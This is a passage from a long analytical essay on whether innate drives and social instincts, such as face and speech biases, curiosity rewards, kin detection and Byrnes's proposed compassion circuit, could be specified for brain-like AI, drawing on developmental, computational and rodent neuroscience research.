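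Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They hand-raised three macaques and played with them several times a day, but wore welders' masks so that the monkeys would not see faces. Normally raised macaques have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects by about 200 days of age. The deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no face patches, but they did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. Their hand-selective areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys.

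Their gaze followed the same pattern. When shown 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at whatever has mattered in their lives. They also disputed Sugita's result, because the preference for faces in his deprived monkeys was not statistically significant.

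The missing face patches support Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The gaze results are weaker evidence against an innate tendency to look at faces, because Arcaro and colleagues did not show the deprived monkeys pictures of faces until the monkeys were 90 days old, and the tendency that Morton and Johnson describe in human babies fades within six weeks. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that long deprivation may cause abnormal development, and that the normal monkeys looked at faces before they had face patches, as we would expect if something else directed their eyes. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a tendency that disappears unless the animal sees faces is hard to distinguish from learning.

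Neither experiment tested whether the pull is necessary, since both took away the faces and left any pull in place. Testing that would require removing the pull while leaving the faces. The deprived monkeys' caretakers fed and played with them using gloved hands, and the monkeys developed patches of cortex that specialised in hands. This suggests that the guidance may not have to be very specific. A tendency to watch moving things, together with ordinary rewards such as food and touch, may be enough to direct a learner to the important parts of its surroundings.

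The timing of the guidance may matter too. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by members of the same research group, the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys began to see faces. If an artificial cortex had a similar critical period, its builder would have to supply guidance from the start, but could restart the program from scratch after a mistake.

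### Newborns and speech

Newborns also prefer speech to many other sounds, but some of this preference may be learned. PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds* explains that a fetus can hear speech starting at about 20 to 24 weeks of pregnancy. *Newborns’ neural tuning to the native language is revealed by infant-directed speech*, a preprint, reports that newborns' brains distinguish their native language from a foreign one. Genes can't specify which language a baby's parents will speak, so the baby must have learned something about it in the womb.

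Whatever is innate may not be specific to speech. Vouloumanos and colleagues (2010), in *The tuning of human neonates' preference for speech*, played newborns speech, rhesus monkey calls and synthetic sounds. The newborns preferred both speech and monkey calls to the synthetic sounds, but did not prefer speech to the calls, as three-month-olds did. A detector that responds equally to speech and monkey calls would still work well for most infants, because they rarely hear monkeys.

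In *An attentional-bias account of language emergence*, Brett Reynolds (2026) argues that evolution gave humans a bias to treat speech as especially reliable evidence when it is addressed to them with eye contact and the rhythm adults use with babies. On his theory, people need no specialised innate machinery for grammar. He proposes three tests: a study of newborns' preferences, a computer simulation that varies the strength of the bias, and a brain-imaging study of newborns. Byrnes cites Reynolds in support of an innate pull toward speech, but those tests still need to be done.

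If Reynolds is right, a builder has less to do because they don't have to program a language faculty. They would still need a detector for speech directed at the machine, which is harder to build than one for speech in general.

### A motion cue that teaches hands and gaze

In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) tested how much a crude innate signal can help a learner. Babies learn early to recognize hands and follow another person's gaze. Both are difficult for a program that only looks for statistical patterns. Hands, for example, are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out.

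Ullman and colleagues gave their program a built-in rule for detecting "mover" events, in which something moves into contact with a stationary thing and the stationary thing then moves or changes. The rule doesn't require the program to recognize any object. It divides each video frame into small squares and looks for motion that enters a square, stops briefly, and leaves the square looking different. The program then learned about hands from around 65 minutes of video of people moving about and handling objects:

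1. It collected the image regions where mover events occurred. About 65% of them showed hands.
2. It trained a hand detector on those regions. The detector was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something. Out of 1,000 hands, it would have found about 20.
3. It followed each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect other poses, and learned where hands are in relation to the face and arms.
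4. It retrained on the larger collection and repeated the process. After three rounds, it was nearly as good as a program trained on hands that people had labelled.

The choice of signal made a large difference. The researchers also tried three general methods for finding interesting parts of an image, and fewer than 2% of the 2,500 regions each method chose showed hands. Pictures of the learner's own hands were also less useful than mover events.

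The program learned to estimate gaze direction from the same mover events. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program treated each event's location as a guess about where the person was looking. It stored the picture of the face with the direction from the face to the event. Given a new person's face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers who saw the same images.

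A programmer could write the mover rule without knowing anything about the hypothalamus. But Ullman and colleagues also gave the program a ready-made face detector and the ability to track objects, and they chose videos full of people using their hands. The general methods the program beat date from 2012 or earlier, so newer learning programs might need less help.

Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording used this result in *Toward an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), which presents an early version of Marblestone's idea that innate signals give the cortex a curriculum. For example, a simple innate detector might first teach the brain to find hands. The brain could then use hands to learn about gaze, and gaze to learn what other people are attending to. Each stage would depend on the one before, so a builder might have to get both the signals and their order right.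 The paper is a proposal, and the hand and gaze program demonstrates only a short part of such a sequence.

### Learning from one child's view

Other experiments leave out the built-in cues. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking life and provided roughly 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The researchers trained a neural network to give similar representations to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different representations to ones that didn't.

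They then had the network choose which of four pictures matched a word. The network chose correctly 61.6% of the time on 22 kinds of object from the child's world, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no innate preference for faces or speech and no drives. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video without any words. Their best networks scored about 70% as high, on average, as a strong network trained on a standard collection of photographs.

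General learning procedures can therefore extract a good deal from a child's experience. But the child wore the camera, so the child's innate drives helped determine what it recorded. If a baby turns toward a face or a moving hand, the camera turns too, and the network benefits from a drive it doesn't have. The child's parents also talked about what the child was looking at, and the network received their speech as written words, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. The networks learned to match and classify pictures, which is far less than a two-year-old learns.

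These experiments are more encouraging for a builder than for a theorist of child development, because a builder doesn't have to make a machine look in the right direction if someone else can choose what it sees. A language model is an extreme example, since its developers give it text that people wrote for other people to read.

### Curiosity

A machine that learns by acting has to choose its own experience, which it can't do with a recording made by someone else. AI researchers have tried to solve this with curiosity rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and pick up a key before scoring any points. A program that starts with random moves almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from.

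Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a reward for unfamiliar screens. They used two neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to predict its output. For a screen x, the reward is

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the fixed network's output and f̂(x) is the prediction. The error is small for screens the program has seen often and large for new ones. If the outputs were the single numbers 0.9 and 0.2, the program would get a reward of 0.49, which would shrink toward zero as it returned to the same screen. With this addition to the game's own points, the program scored higher than the average human player.

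In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and other colleagues removed the game points and rewarded programs only for reaching situations they had failed to predict. The programs still made progress in many games. But people design games so that exploring leads to progress and losing sends the player back to a familiar start. When the researchers put a television with randomly changing channels in a maze, the program progressed much more slowly because it could never learn to predict the next picture.

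The television illustrates Byrnes's concern that curiosity alone might lead a learner to study cloud shapes forever. He also distinguishes curiosity from the prediction that the cortex does constantly. A cortex can adjust its connections whenever it predicts wrongly, but something else has to make the animal look for surprises. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that this drive might come from the organisation of the cortex itself. Byrnes replied that the cortex surely sends information about its activity to the brainstem, and that which side of the connection we count as the source of the drive is partly a matter of choice. If the reader is right, someone who reverse-engineered the cortex would get curiosity with it.

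A few lines of code can give a game-playing agent a usable curiosity drive, but the real world has far more random noise than a game does, and a learner driven only by curiosity can get stuck watching it. A brain-like learner would probably also need some pull toward people, speech or useful objects.

### Whether the social instincts are part of the necessary support

Byrnes does not count social instincts among the innate supports that intelligence requires, because people whose social instincts differ widely are all generally intelligent. He doubts that sociopaths or autistic people have differently designed social circuits. He suspects that each social drive varies in strength from person to person, and that in some people one of them is so weak that it is effectively absent. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the greatest scientists.

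People can also learn a lot about a feeling that doesn't motivate them. Byrnes refers to Jon Ronson's *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy. The psychopaths became better at faking empathy to manipulate others. They evidently came to understand other people's feelings better without caring more about those feelings, though their wish to manipulate people gave them a reason to learn.

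The examples have a selection problem because Byrnes starts with people who are clearly capable and observes which drives they lack. If some other social drive were essential, people born without it would not be in his sample. This matters for autism, since autistic people range from leading scientists to people who never speak. Neuroscience News reported in January 2026 that about two-thirds of autistic children who did not speak at first developed spoken language after early intervention. The remaining third may have had difficulties unrelated to social drives, so they don't prove that such drives are essential either.

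The patient S.M. is a poor example of someone who learned without social drives. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, probably in late childhood, after she had learned to speak. Byrnes also counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so by his account the damage left her innate circuits intact.

S.M.'s case does provide some evidence about attention. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she couldn't recognize fear in photographs of faces because she did not look at the eyes. Telling her to look there made up for the missing pull on her attention, and she then recognized fear as well as anyone else, but she went back to her old habit when they stopped reminding her.

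A more serious objection to Byrnes is that human intelligence depends on learning from other people. Nobody who grew up alone would invent language, arithmetic and metalworking. Children also seem to need more than exposure. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) gave nine-month-old American babies 12 sessions of Mandarin. Babies who played with a live speaker learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds, while those who got the same material from video or audio recordings did not.

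Springer Nature Research Communities' *Before the First Word* suggests that a live speaker lets a baby make a sound, watch the speaker's face, get a response and try again. Edgar, Todd and Bahrick (2022) propose that attention to faces and voices is critical for babies to benefit from what their parents say, though they describe much of the earlier support for this idea as indirect.

None of this requires compassion or guilt. A machine could pay attention to people, try things out and learn from how they respond without caring what happens to them. Language models learned language with even less interaction, although they needed far more words than a child hears.

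Imitation is a harder problem for Byrnes. He argues that people imitate only when they want to, often out of admiration. If so, a brain-like learner without social drives would lack one of the main ways children pick up skills. Byrnes could reply that it would copy whatever it expected to be useful, but a beginner knows too little to judge that. A builder would have to give it another reason to imitate at first, perhaps by rewarding it for reproducing what its teachers do. This would replicate only one effect of admiration, but it could be enough to make the machine skilful.

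### How much delay this would buy

In the formula given earlier, the date of AGI depends on whichever comes later: C, when someone understands cortical learning, or A, when someone gets the essential drives working. The need for innate support therefore delays AGI by

max(0, A − C)

years. In the invented timetable, C was 2036 and A was 2030, so the delay was zero. If the essential drives took until 2040, AGI would arrive in 2042 instead of 2038. That would still be eight years before anyone understood the social instincts.

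Builders may need a working cortical algorithm to find out which drives it requires, so they may not be able to finish the drives first, as the formula implies they could. If they try six combinations of curiosity, speech detection and other signals one after another, and each takes four months to train, the search adds two years after the algorithm is discovered. With enough computers to try all six at once, it adds four months.

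Crude signals will also fail in ways that take time to fix. A machine rewarded for hearing speech might stay beside a radio. Its builders could instead reward speech that comes soon after the machine's own sounds or movements, which would favour people who respond to it. The program for this would still be short, and writing it wouldn't require mapping a brainstem.

The need for support could cause a longer delay if it led researchers to reject the correct cortical algorithm. Without suitable guidance, the algorithm might perform so badly that they gave it up. They would then have to work out the algorithm and the guidance signals together, since a failure could come from either. This would delay C itself, perhaps by many years. Testing on recordings that a child's own drives have already directed would reduce this risk, because a good algorithm should learn something from them even without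 drives of its own.

The evidence favours a short delay, from a few months to a few years. The innate signals that researchers have identified in babies are crude, and programmers can already write substitutes for several of them. Building those substitutes by trial and error would also teach people little about compassion or guilt. The delay would be long enough to remove Byrnes's worry only if a cortex couldn't become capable without something close to the full set of human social drives, and no experiment so far suggests this.

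## Specifying innate drives from behavior instead of circuits

A programmer can imitate a baby's pull toward faces without knowing which neurons produce it, and the same might be true of compassion. On this view, the programmer only needs a functional specification, which describes what triggers a drive and what it makes an animal do. Psychologists and ethologists, who study animal behavior, could then specify the social instincts before anyone maps the hypothalamus. If they finished before theorists worked out cortical learning, the work would happen in the order Byrnes wants.

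Byrnes's own goal is close to this. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he asks for "legible pseudocode", an outline of a program that a person can read. It should fit how people behave and make evolutionary sense, and the only requirement concerning circuits is that neurons could carry it out.

### Finding the trigger

Ethologists have long found what triggers innate behaviors by showing animals models and changing one feature at a time, which takes patience but no equipment other than the models. Male sticklebacks turn red underneath in the breeding season and attack rivals that enter their territory. Niko Tinbergen reported in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) that they attacked crude lumps with a red underside more than an accurate model of a stickleback without the red. Ethologists call such a feature a sign stimulus. Not every later experiment found that red provokes sticklebacks.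 Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model head.

*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) examines how people come to treat someone as a brother or sister. It uses existing differences between families, because researchers can't raise children in experimentally altered ones. Children can't see genes, and they can't learn which signs indicate a relative without already knowing who their relatives are. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that evolution must have specified the signs, and they proposed two: seeing your own mother care for the other child as a newborn, and the number of years you live together while growing up. In their theory, the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness, the kinship index, which affects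 both generosity and sexual aversion.

They tested the theory on more than 600 people. Among younger siblings, who can't have seen their mother care for an older sibling as a newborn, those who had spent more years with that sibling helped them more, felt more disgust at the thought of incest and morally disapproved of it more strongly in others. Among older siblings who had seen their mother care for the newborn, the number of years together didn't predict any of these.

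In 128 pairs where the participant was the older sibling, having seen the mother with the newborn correlated with helping at 0.32, and still at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. Years together correlated at 0.24, but this fell to 0.04 after they controlled for the newborn cue. If the brain simply added the two cues, both should have kept some effect. The results suggest a rule that a programmer could write in two lines:

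- If you saw your mother care for this person as a newborn, set the kinship index high.
- Otherwise, raise it with each year you live together in childhood.

The rule also does not seem to depend on what people believe about genetic relatedness. Participants who believed that a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling still felt closer to that sibling the longer they had lived together. This fits Byrnes's view that innate circuits have their own sources of information.

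The study shows how much psychologists can learn without examining neurons, but the rule is incomplete. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in helping. Researchers also disagree on details. Lieberman and colleagues found no early period in which living together counts most, whereas Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found signs of one in men who lacked the newborn cue. Lieberman and colleagues also reported that moral disapproval of incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports the reverse.

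### Formulas for reward

Once we know what triggers a drive, we still have to say how rewarding each outcome is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for needs such as hunger and thirst. They describe the body as a list of quantities, each with a target. The animal's overall drive is its distance from those targets,

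D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, h*ᵢ is its target, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for eating or drinking is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2. An animal that is 3 units short of water and needs nothing else has a drive of 9. One unit of water lowers this to 4, so the reward is 5. An animal that is only 1 unit short gets a reward of 1 for the same drink. If the first animal is also 3 units short of food, its reward for the drink falls to about 2.9. This is consistent with experiments in which a strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying other needs.

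Food and water take time to reach the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates their effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals started pecking a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but ignored one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet they stopped after the same total amount of water, whichever route it took. A programmer who rewarded "whatever reduces thirst" would therefore get the animal's drive wrong, and the experimenters could discover this from behavior alone.

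It is harder to write compassion this way, because nobody knows which quantity it would keep near a target. An alternative is to let a computer search for the reward function, as evolution did. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function for a learner as the one that maximizes

E[F(h)],

where h is the history of one simulated life, F is the fitness score for that life, and E is the average over the environments in which the learner might find itself.

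Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. The animal gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

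The best reward function gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though fitness did not depend on thirst directly. Reward functions based only on fitness did worse. If the thirst penalty was too small, the animal neglected water, but some reward functions that kept it from being thirsty most of the time also left it with low fitness.

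So knowing what a drive is for doesn't tell us what the drive is. Singh and colleagues found the answer by exhaustive search, but they had only four situations to score. Each simulated life lasted 75,000 steps, so even one life per reward function would take 243 million steps, and they averaged over many lives. A search for social instincts would need a simulated society instead of a grid, as well as a fitness score. If that score imitated natural selection, the search might produce spite and deceit along with compassion.

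### Many motives for the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions typically fit the same behavior. Mario Martin points out in a university lecture that even a reward of zero for everything fits, because no action is then better than any other.

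Suppose Nadia pays a friend's overdue bill. Let s be how much her sympathy is worth to her, a the friend's approval, and m the repayment she expects. If paying costs her 3, she pays whenever

s + a + m > 3.

If the total is 5, an observer can't tell whether it comes from sympathy, approval or expected repayment. The three motives lead to different behavior only when circumstances change:

| Situation | Only sympathy (s = 5) | Only approval (a = 5) | Only repayment (m = 5) |
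|---|---|---|---|
| The friend will know and can repay her | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The friend will know but can never repay her | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Nobody will ever know who paid | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

A wish for approval would produce some of the same secret kindness as sympathy, though probably less of it, so we can't identify sympathy just by finding out whether people are kind when they think nobody is watching. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Social drives 2* that people can feel a little approval just by imagining how they look to others, and he wouldn't be surprised if some do so 10,000 times a day. Nadia could pay in secret and enjoy imagining her friend's gratitude. She might also feel uneasy about refusing, even if she is sure nobody will find out, because the situation resembles others in which people did find out.

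Mathematical results offer some hope. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely change what each action leads to needs only a small number of well-chosen environments to learn as much as possible about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for one standard model of choice, behavior in two sufficiently different environments can reveal the whole reward function except for an added constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding 10 to every reward would not change which action is best.

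Experimenters have much less control over people's lives, and they don't know exactly how people turn rewards into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes how far an agent can depart from the assumed model of choice before the inferred reward is wrong. Such errors can stay hidden until circumstances change. In a toy problem from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), about 40% of the reward functions that reproduced the observed behavior generalized poorly to new tasks.

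Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments can settle questions about social drives. A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested an experiment on guilt that would vary whether people could be found out and whether they could make amends. Byrnes replied that he could usually explain such results whichever way they came out, partly because experimenters don't know what their subjects are thinking about. If he is right, the experiment would also give his theory little support.

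A builder has an easier task than a psychologist, because the builder doesn't have to know how much of human kindness comes from sympathy and how much from the hope of getting something in return. The builder can decide to give the machine the first motive and leave out the second, but then has to turn sympathy into a working program.

### The symbol grounding problem

"Reward the machine when its friend is happy" is a functional specification, but a program also needs some way to detect a friend and happiness. The difficulty, known as the symbol grounding problem, is that a fixed circuit can't look up the cortex's learned pattern for "my friend is happy" or, in a mouse, for a bird of prey.

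Many thoughts about people, unlike a diving bird, have no simple look or sound that an innate detector could recognize. In Byrnes's example, a person hears that someone finds them attractive. Their reaction depends heavily on who that someone is, yet the brain builds the thought from the same kinds of information whoever it is. The rough location of the cortical areas that handle speech or faces would therefore not help an innate circuit tell these cases apart.

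Functional theories from psychology often leave this step out. Lieberman and colleagues include "monitoring circuitry" that registers a mother caring for a newborn, but they don't explain how it recognizes the mother or the newborn. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology describes pride as an internal signal that helps people judge whether an act would earn enough respect to outweigh its downsides. Pride may do this, but it isn't obvious how an innate circuit could determine what other people respect.

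Unlike evolution, a builder could show the machine many labelled recordings of happy and unhappy people and train a detector on the machine's internal activity. But the detector might learn to recognize smiles instead of happiness, and it could stop working as the machine's concepts changed.

Beren Millidge is more optimistic. In a 2023 essay that Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, Millidge argues that the basic ability to respond to other people's emotions as if they were our own follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, so it did not have to evolve for its social benefits. For example, a friend's stubbed toe resembles our own, so some of the learned prediction of pain could carry over. If he is right, a builder might get some empathy without specifying it.

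Byrnes objects that brains readily learn to feel differently about somewhat similar things, such as tofu and feta. Suppose a predictor forecasts pain of 0.8 when a friend stubs a toe. No pain arrives, so the forecast was too high by 0.8. If the brain corrects a tenth of the error each time, the forecast will fall to about 0.1 after 20 stubbed toes. On this argument, lasting empathy needs something that prevents the correction.

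### Byrnes's proposed circuit

In the 2024 sketch, Byrnes tries to work out what that something could be. He starts from what social instincts do and looks for a way to build them from parts the brain probably has. We can illustrate the proposal with an invented example in which Lena's friend Omar walks into the room looking miserable.

1. **Innate detectors respond to Omar.** Crude circuits in Lena's brainstem react to a human face, voice or way of walking. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means roughly "thinking of another person".
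2. **A predictor extends the signal to thoughts.** Cells in or near the amygdala and striatum learn which patterns in Lena's cortex accompany the signal. Later, those patterns can switch it on when she merely thinks of Omar.
3. **The brainstem controls what the predictors learn.** If Lena was daydreaming about a concert, the brainstem draws her attention to Omar, so the predictor connects the signal with him and not with the concert. Learning nearly stops while she is only imagining or remembering.
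4. **Another predictor learns about Lena's own feelings.** When she pays attention to her body, it learns which patterns in her cortex go with her own pleasure and displeasure.
5. **Her brain briefly uses that predictor on Omar.** The "thinking of another person" signal makes her cortex ignore her own body for a fraction of a second. The feelings it represents at that moment are the ones she associates with Omar, so the predictor forecasts displeasure. Learning is off, which keeps the brain from correcting the forecast.
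6. **The steering subsystem combines the signals.** When it receives a forecast of displeasure together with "thinking of another person", it treats the displeasure as Omar's.

The steering subsystem only needs to detect displeasure, which it already does when Lena herself is unhappy, so it never has to find her concept of Omar. Byrnes infers that social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or believe. If Omar is looking at a saxophone, for example, Lena's hypothalamus has no concept of a saxophone to respond to.

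Two more quantities turn Omar's apparent feeling into a reward. One is a setting that runs from enemy to friend, and the other is arousal, the jolt of alertness that shows how much is at stake in dealing with him. Leaving out complications that Byrnes mentions, the reward is roughly

r = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure.

If arousal is 0.5, friendship is 0.8 and Omar's apparent pleasure is −1, Lena's reward is −0.4, so she will want to cheer him up. If he were an enemy, with friendship at −0.8, her reward would be +0.4 and she would enjoy his misery. Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

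### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. The detectors in step 1 respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns toward us, or calls for our attention. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about us. If Omar looks at Lena and seems pleased, her brain rewards her just as he is having a pleasant thought about her. After many such moments, she wants him to feel good about her in particular.

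He therefore sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **You see them as a friend** | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| **You see them as an enemy** | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Sympathy reward is positive when a friend or someone else who matters to you seems to feel pleasure, and negative when they seem to feel displeasure. Approval reward is positive when such a person seems to have good feelings about you or what you are doing, and negative when their feelings seem bad. Imagining these situations can produce a weaker version of either reward. The names refer to groups of situations, so a brain could have both rewards without a separate circuit for each.

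The circuit explains many social motives with few parts. Byrnes traces compassion mainly to sympathy reward, and pride, blame-avoidance, much status-seeking and the wish to follow norms mainly to approval reward. The circuit also explains some unattractive behavior. Sympathy reward depends on how Omar seems to be doing, so Lena can escape the penalty by helping him, looking away, or persuading herself that he is fine. Someone who wrote a functional specification from examples of kindness could easily miss the last two.

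Byrnes says that compassion and the desire to be liked vary somewhat independently across people, and he thinks experience explains why, even if one circuit produces both rewards. A person who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but does react to eye contact will get most of their reward while others are thinking about them, and so will develop a stronger wish for approval than for other people's happiness. He expects thrill-seekers and others with low arousal to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked. Unlike much of the theory, a psychologist could test this prediction with a questionnaire and a measure of arousal.

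### What the sketch lacks

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the use of attention, and much less sure about the compassion/spite circuit itself, which he calls oversimplified at best. His views have changed as he has thought about more examples. He used to think we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them, and now thinks this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. He once counted envy as a social instinct and no longer does. In June 2026 he advised readers not to bother with *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his older account of the subject. A careful theorist can evidently draw several different conclusions about the same drive from everyday experience.

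The largest gap in the function is what determines the setting for friend and enemy. Byrnes suggests that people move toward "friend" when good things happen around them, but he expects many other innate circuits to affect the setting and leaves them for later. The gap affects other parts of the theory. A reader of *Social drives 2* asked why people would start punishing harmless breaches of fashion if they wanted only approval, since nobody would approve until punishment was customary. Byrnes answered that people first start to see someone as an enemy for ordinary reasons, such as a quarrel over what to have for dinner, and that others then learn what such anger means. He admitted that he had not worked out the mechanism that turns a friend into an enemy.

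He also doesn't know where the "thinking of another person" signal is, though he would look first among the small cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He expects the friend and enemy settings to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them. He isn't certain which part of the midbrain detects faces, or which chemicals shift attention away from the body. Experiments on rodents, where researchers can measure and switch on particular cells, may answer some of these questions.

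Byrnes suggests starting with a detector for other members of the species, such as the one for faces. Researchers could trace where its neurons send signals and study each place in turn. If none of them seemed to carry a general signal for "thinking of another person", the first step of the proposal would be in doubt.

A builder who didn't want to wait could program the circuit now with a guess for each missing piece. But if the machine turned out unkind, they would have many possible explanations. The circuit or the builder's rule for telling friends from enemies might be wrong, or human kindness might also depend on drives the circuit leaves out. Byrnes thinks love, loneliness, play and the urge to think about other people each have their own circuitry, and he has a detailed proposal for only some of them.

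## What rodent social circuits reveal about people

Byrnes's sketch of compassion relies on a signal for "thinking of another person" and a setting that ranges from enemy to friend, but nobody has found either in a human brain. Researchers can study mouse brains with invasive methods that they can't use on healthy people, and since 2011 they have traced several social behaviors in mice to small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If these circuits work much the same way in people, the social instincts may be easier to decipher than Byrnes fears.

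### Switching neurons on and off

To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers change its activity and watch the animal. The main method for switching neurons on is optogenetics. Researchers inject a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that forms a channel in the cell's outer membrane. Blue light, delivered through a thin fibre implanted in the brain, opens the channel and lets in charged particles, which make the neuron fire. To affect only one type of neuron, researchers breed mice in which only that type makes a particular enzyme, then use a virus whose gene works only in cells that make the enzyme.

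Other channels let in chloride, which quiets a neuron. Some of these open in light and others in response to a drug. Researchers can also kill a chosen type of neuron by giving it the gene for diphtheria toxin.

Researchers have two main ways to record brain activity in a moving animal. They can use fine wires to pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons. They can also add a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires, and film the flashes with a microscope small enough for a mouse to carry on its head.

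Switching neurons on shows whether their activity can produce a behavior, and switching them off shows whether the animal needs them for it.

### Neurons for attack

Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus had already made rats, cats and monkeys attack, but a current also excites fibres passing through from elsewhere, as *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* explains. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) instead used light aimed at one corner of the ventromedial hypothalamus, a patch about 0.7 millimetres long in a mouse.

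Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males. With the light on, 11 of 16 males did so, usually within five seconds. Two of eight attacked an inflated glove when it lay still, and six of eight attacked it when it moved. A mouse that was alone when the light came on mostly explored.

Lin and colleagues also gave 33 male mice a channel that quiets neurons in the presence of a drug. After a dose, the mice fought less, and a quarter did not attack at all. Eight days later, their aggression had returned.

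The light's effect depended on the stage of mating. Before a male had mounted a female, the light made him attack her in over 80% of trials. During intercourse the same light often had no effect, but after ejaculation it triggered attacks as effectively as before. A builder who copied only the rule "attack when these neurons fire" would leave out the circuit that suppresses attacks during mating.

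The neurons affect what a mouse wants as well as how it moves. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which males learned to poke their noses into a hole for access to a weaker male, whom they then attacked. Weak stimulation made them poke sooner. Silencing the area made them poke less for a fight but did not reduce their poking for water. A circuit that only coordinated biting would not have this effect, so the attack neurons seem closer to an innate drive than the swallowing circuit is.

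Experience changes the attack area too. In males with no sexual experience, its neurons responded to males and females in heavily overlapping patterns, but the patterns became distinct after brief experience with females. This change looks more complicated than the counter for won fights that Byrnes describes. But it may begin in the medial amygdala, which sends information about smells to the attack area and which Byrnes counts among the learning areas.

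### A state that outlasts the fight

When Lin and colleagues recorded from 104 neurons in the area, 43 fired more in the presence of another male, but only five of these responded exclusively during attacks. It was unclear how the area could control fighting with so few neurons specific to fighting.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for an answer in the combined activity of many neurons. They fitted a mathematical model to recordings from six males, which reduced the activity to seven or eight quantities. Without new input, each quantity fades at its own rate, roughly as

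x(t) = x(0)e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the time constant. If τ is 5 seconds, less than 2% of the signal remains after 20 seconds. If τ is 50 seconds, about two-thirds remains.

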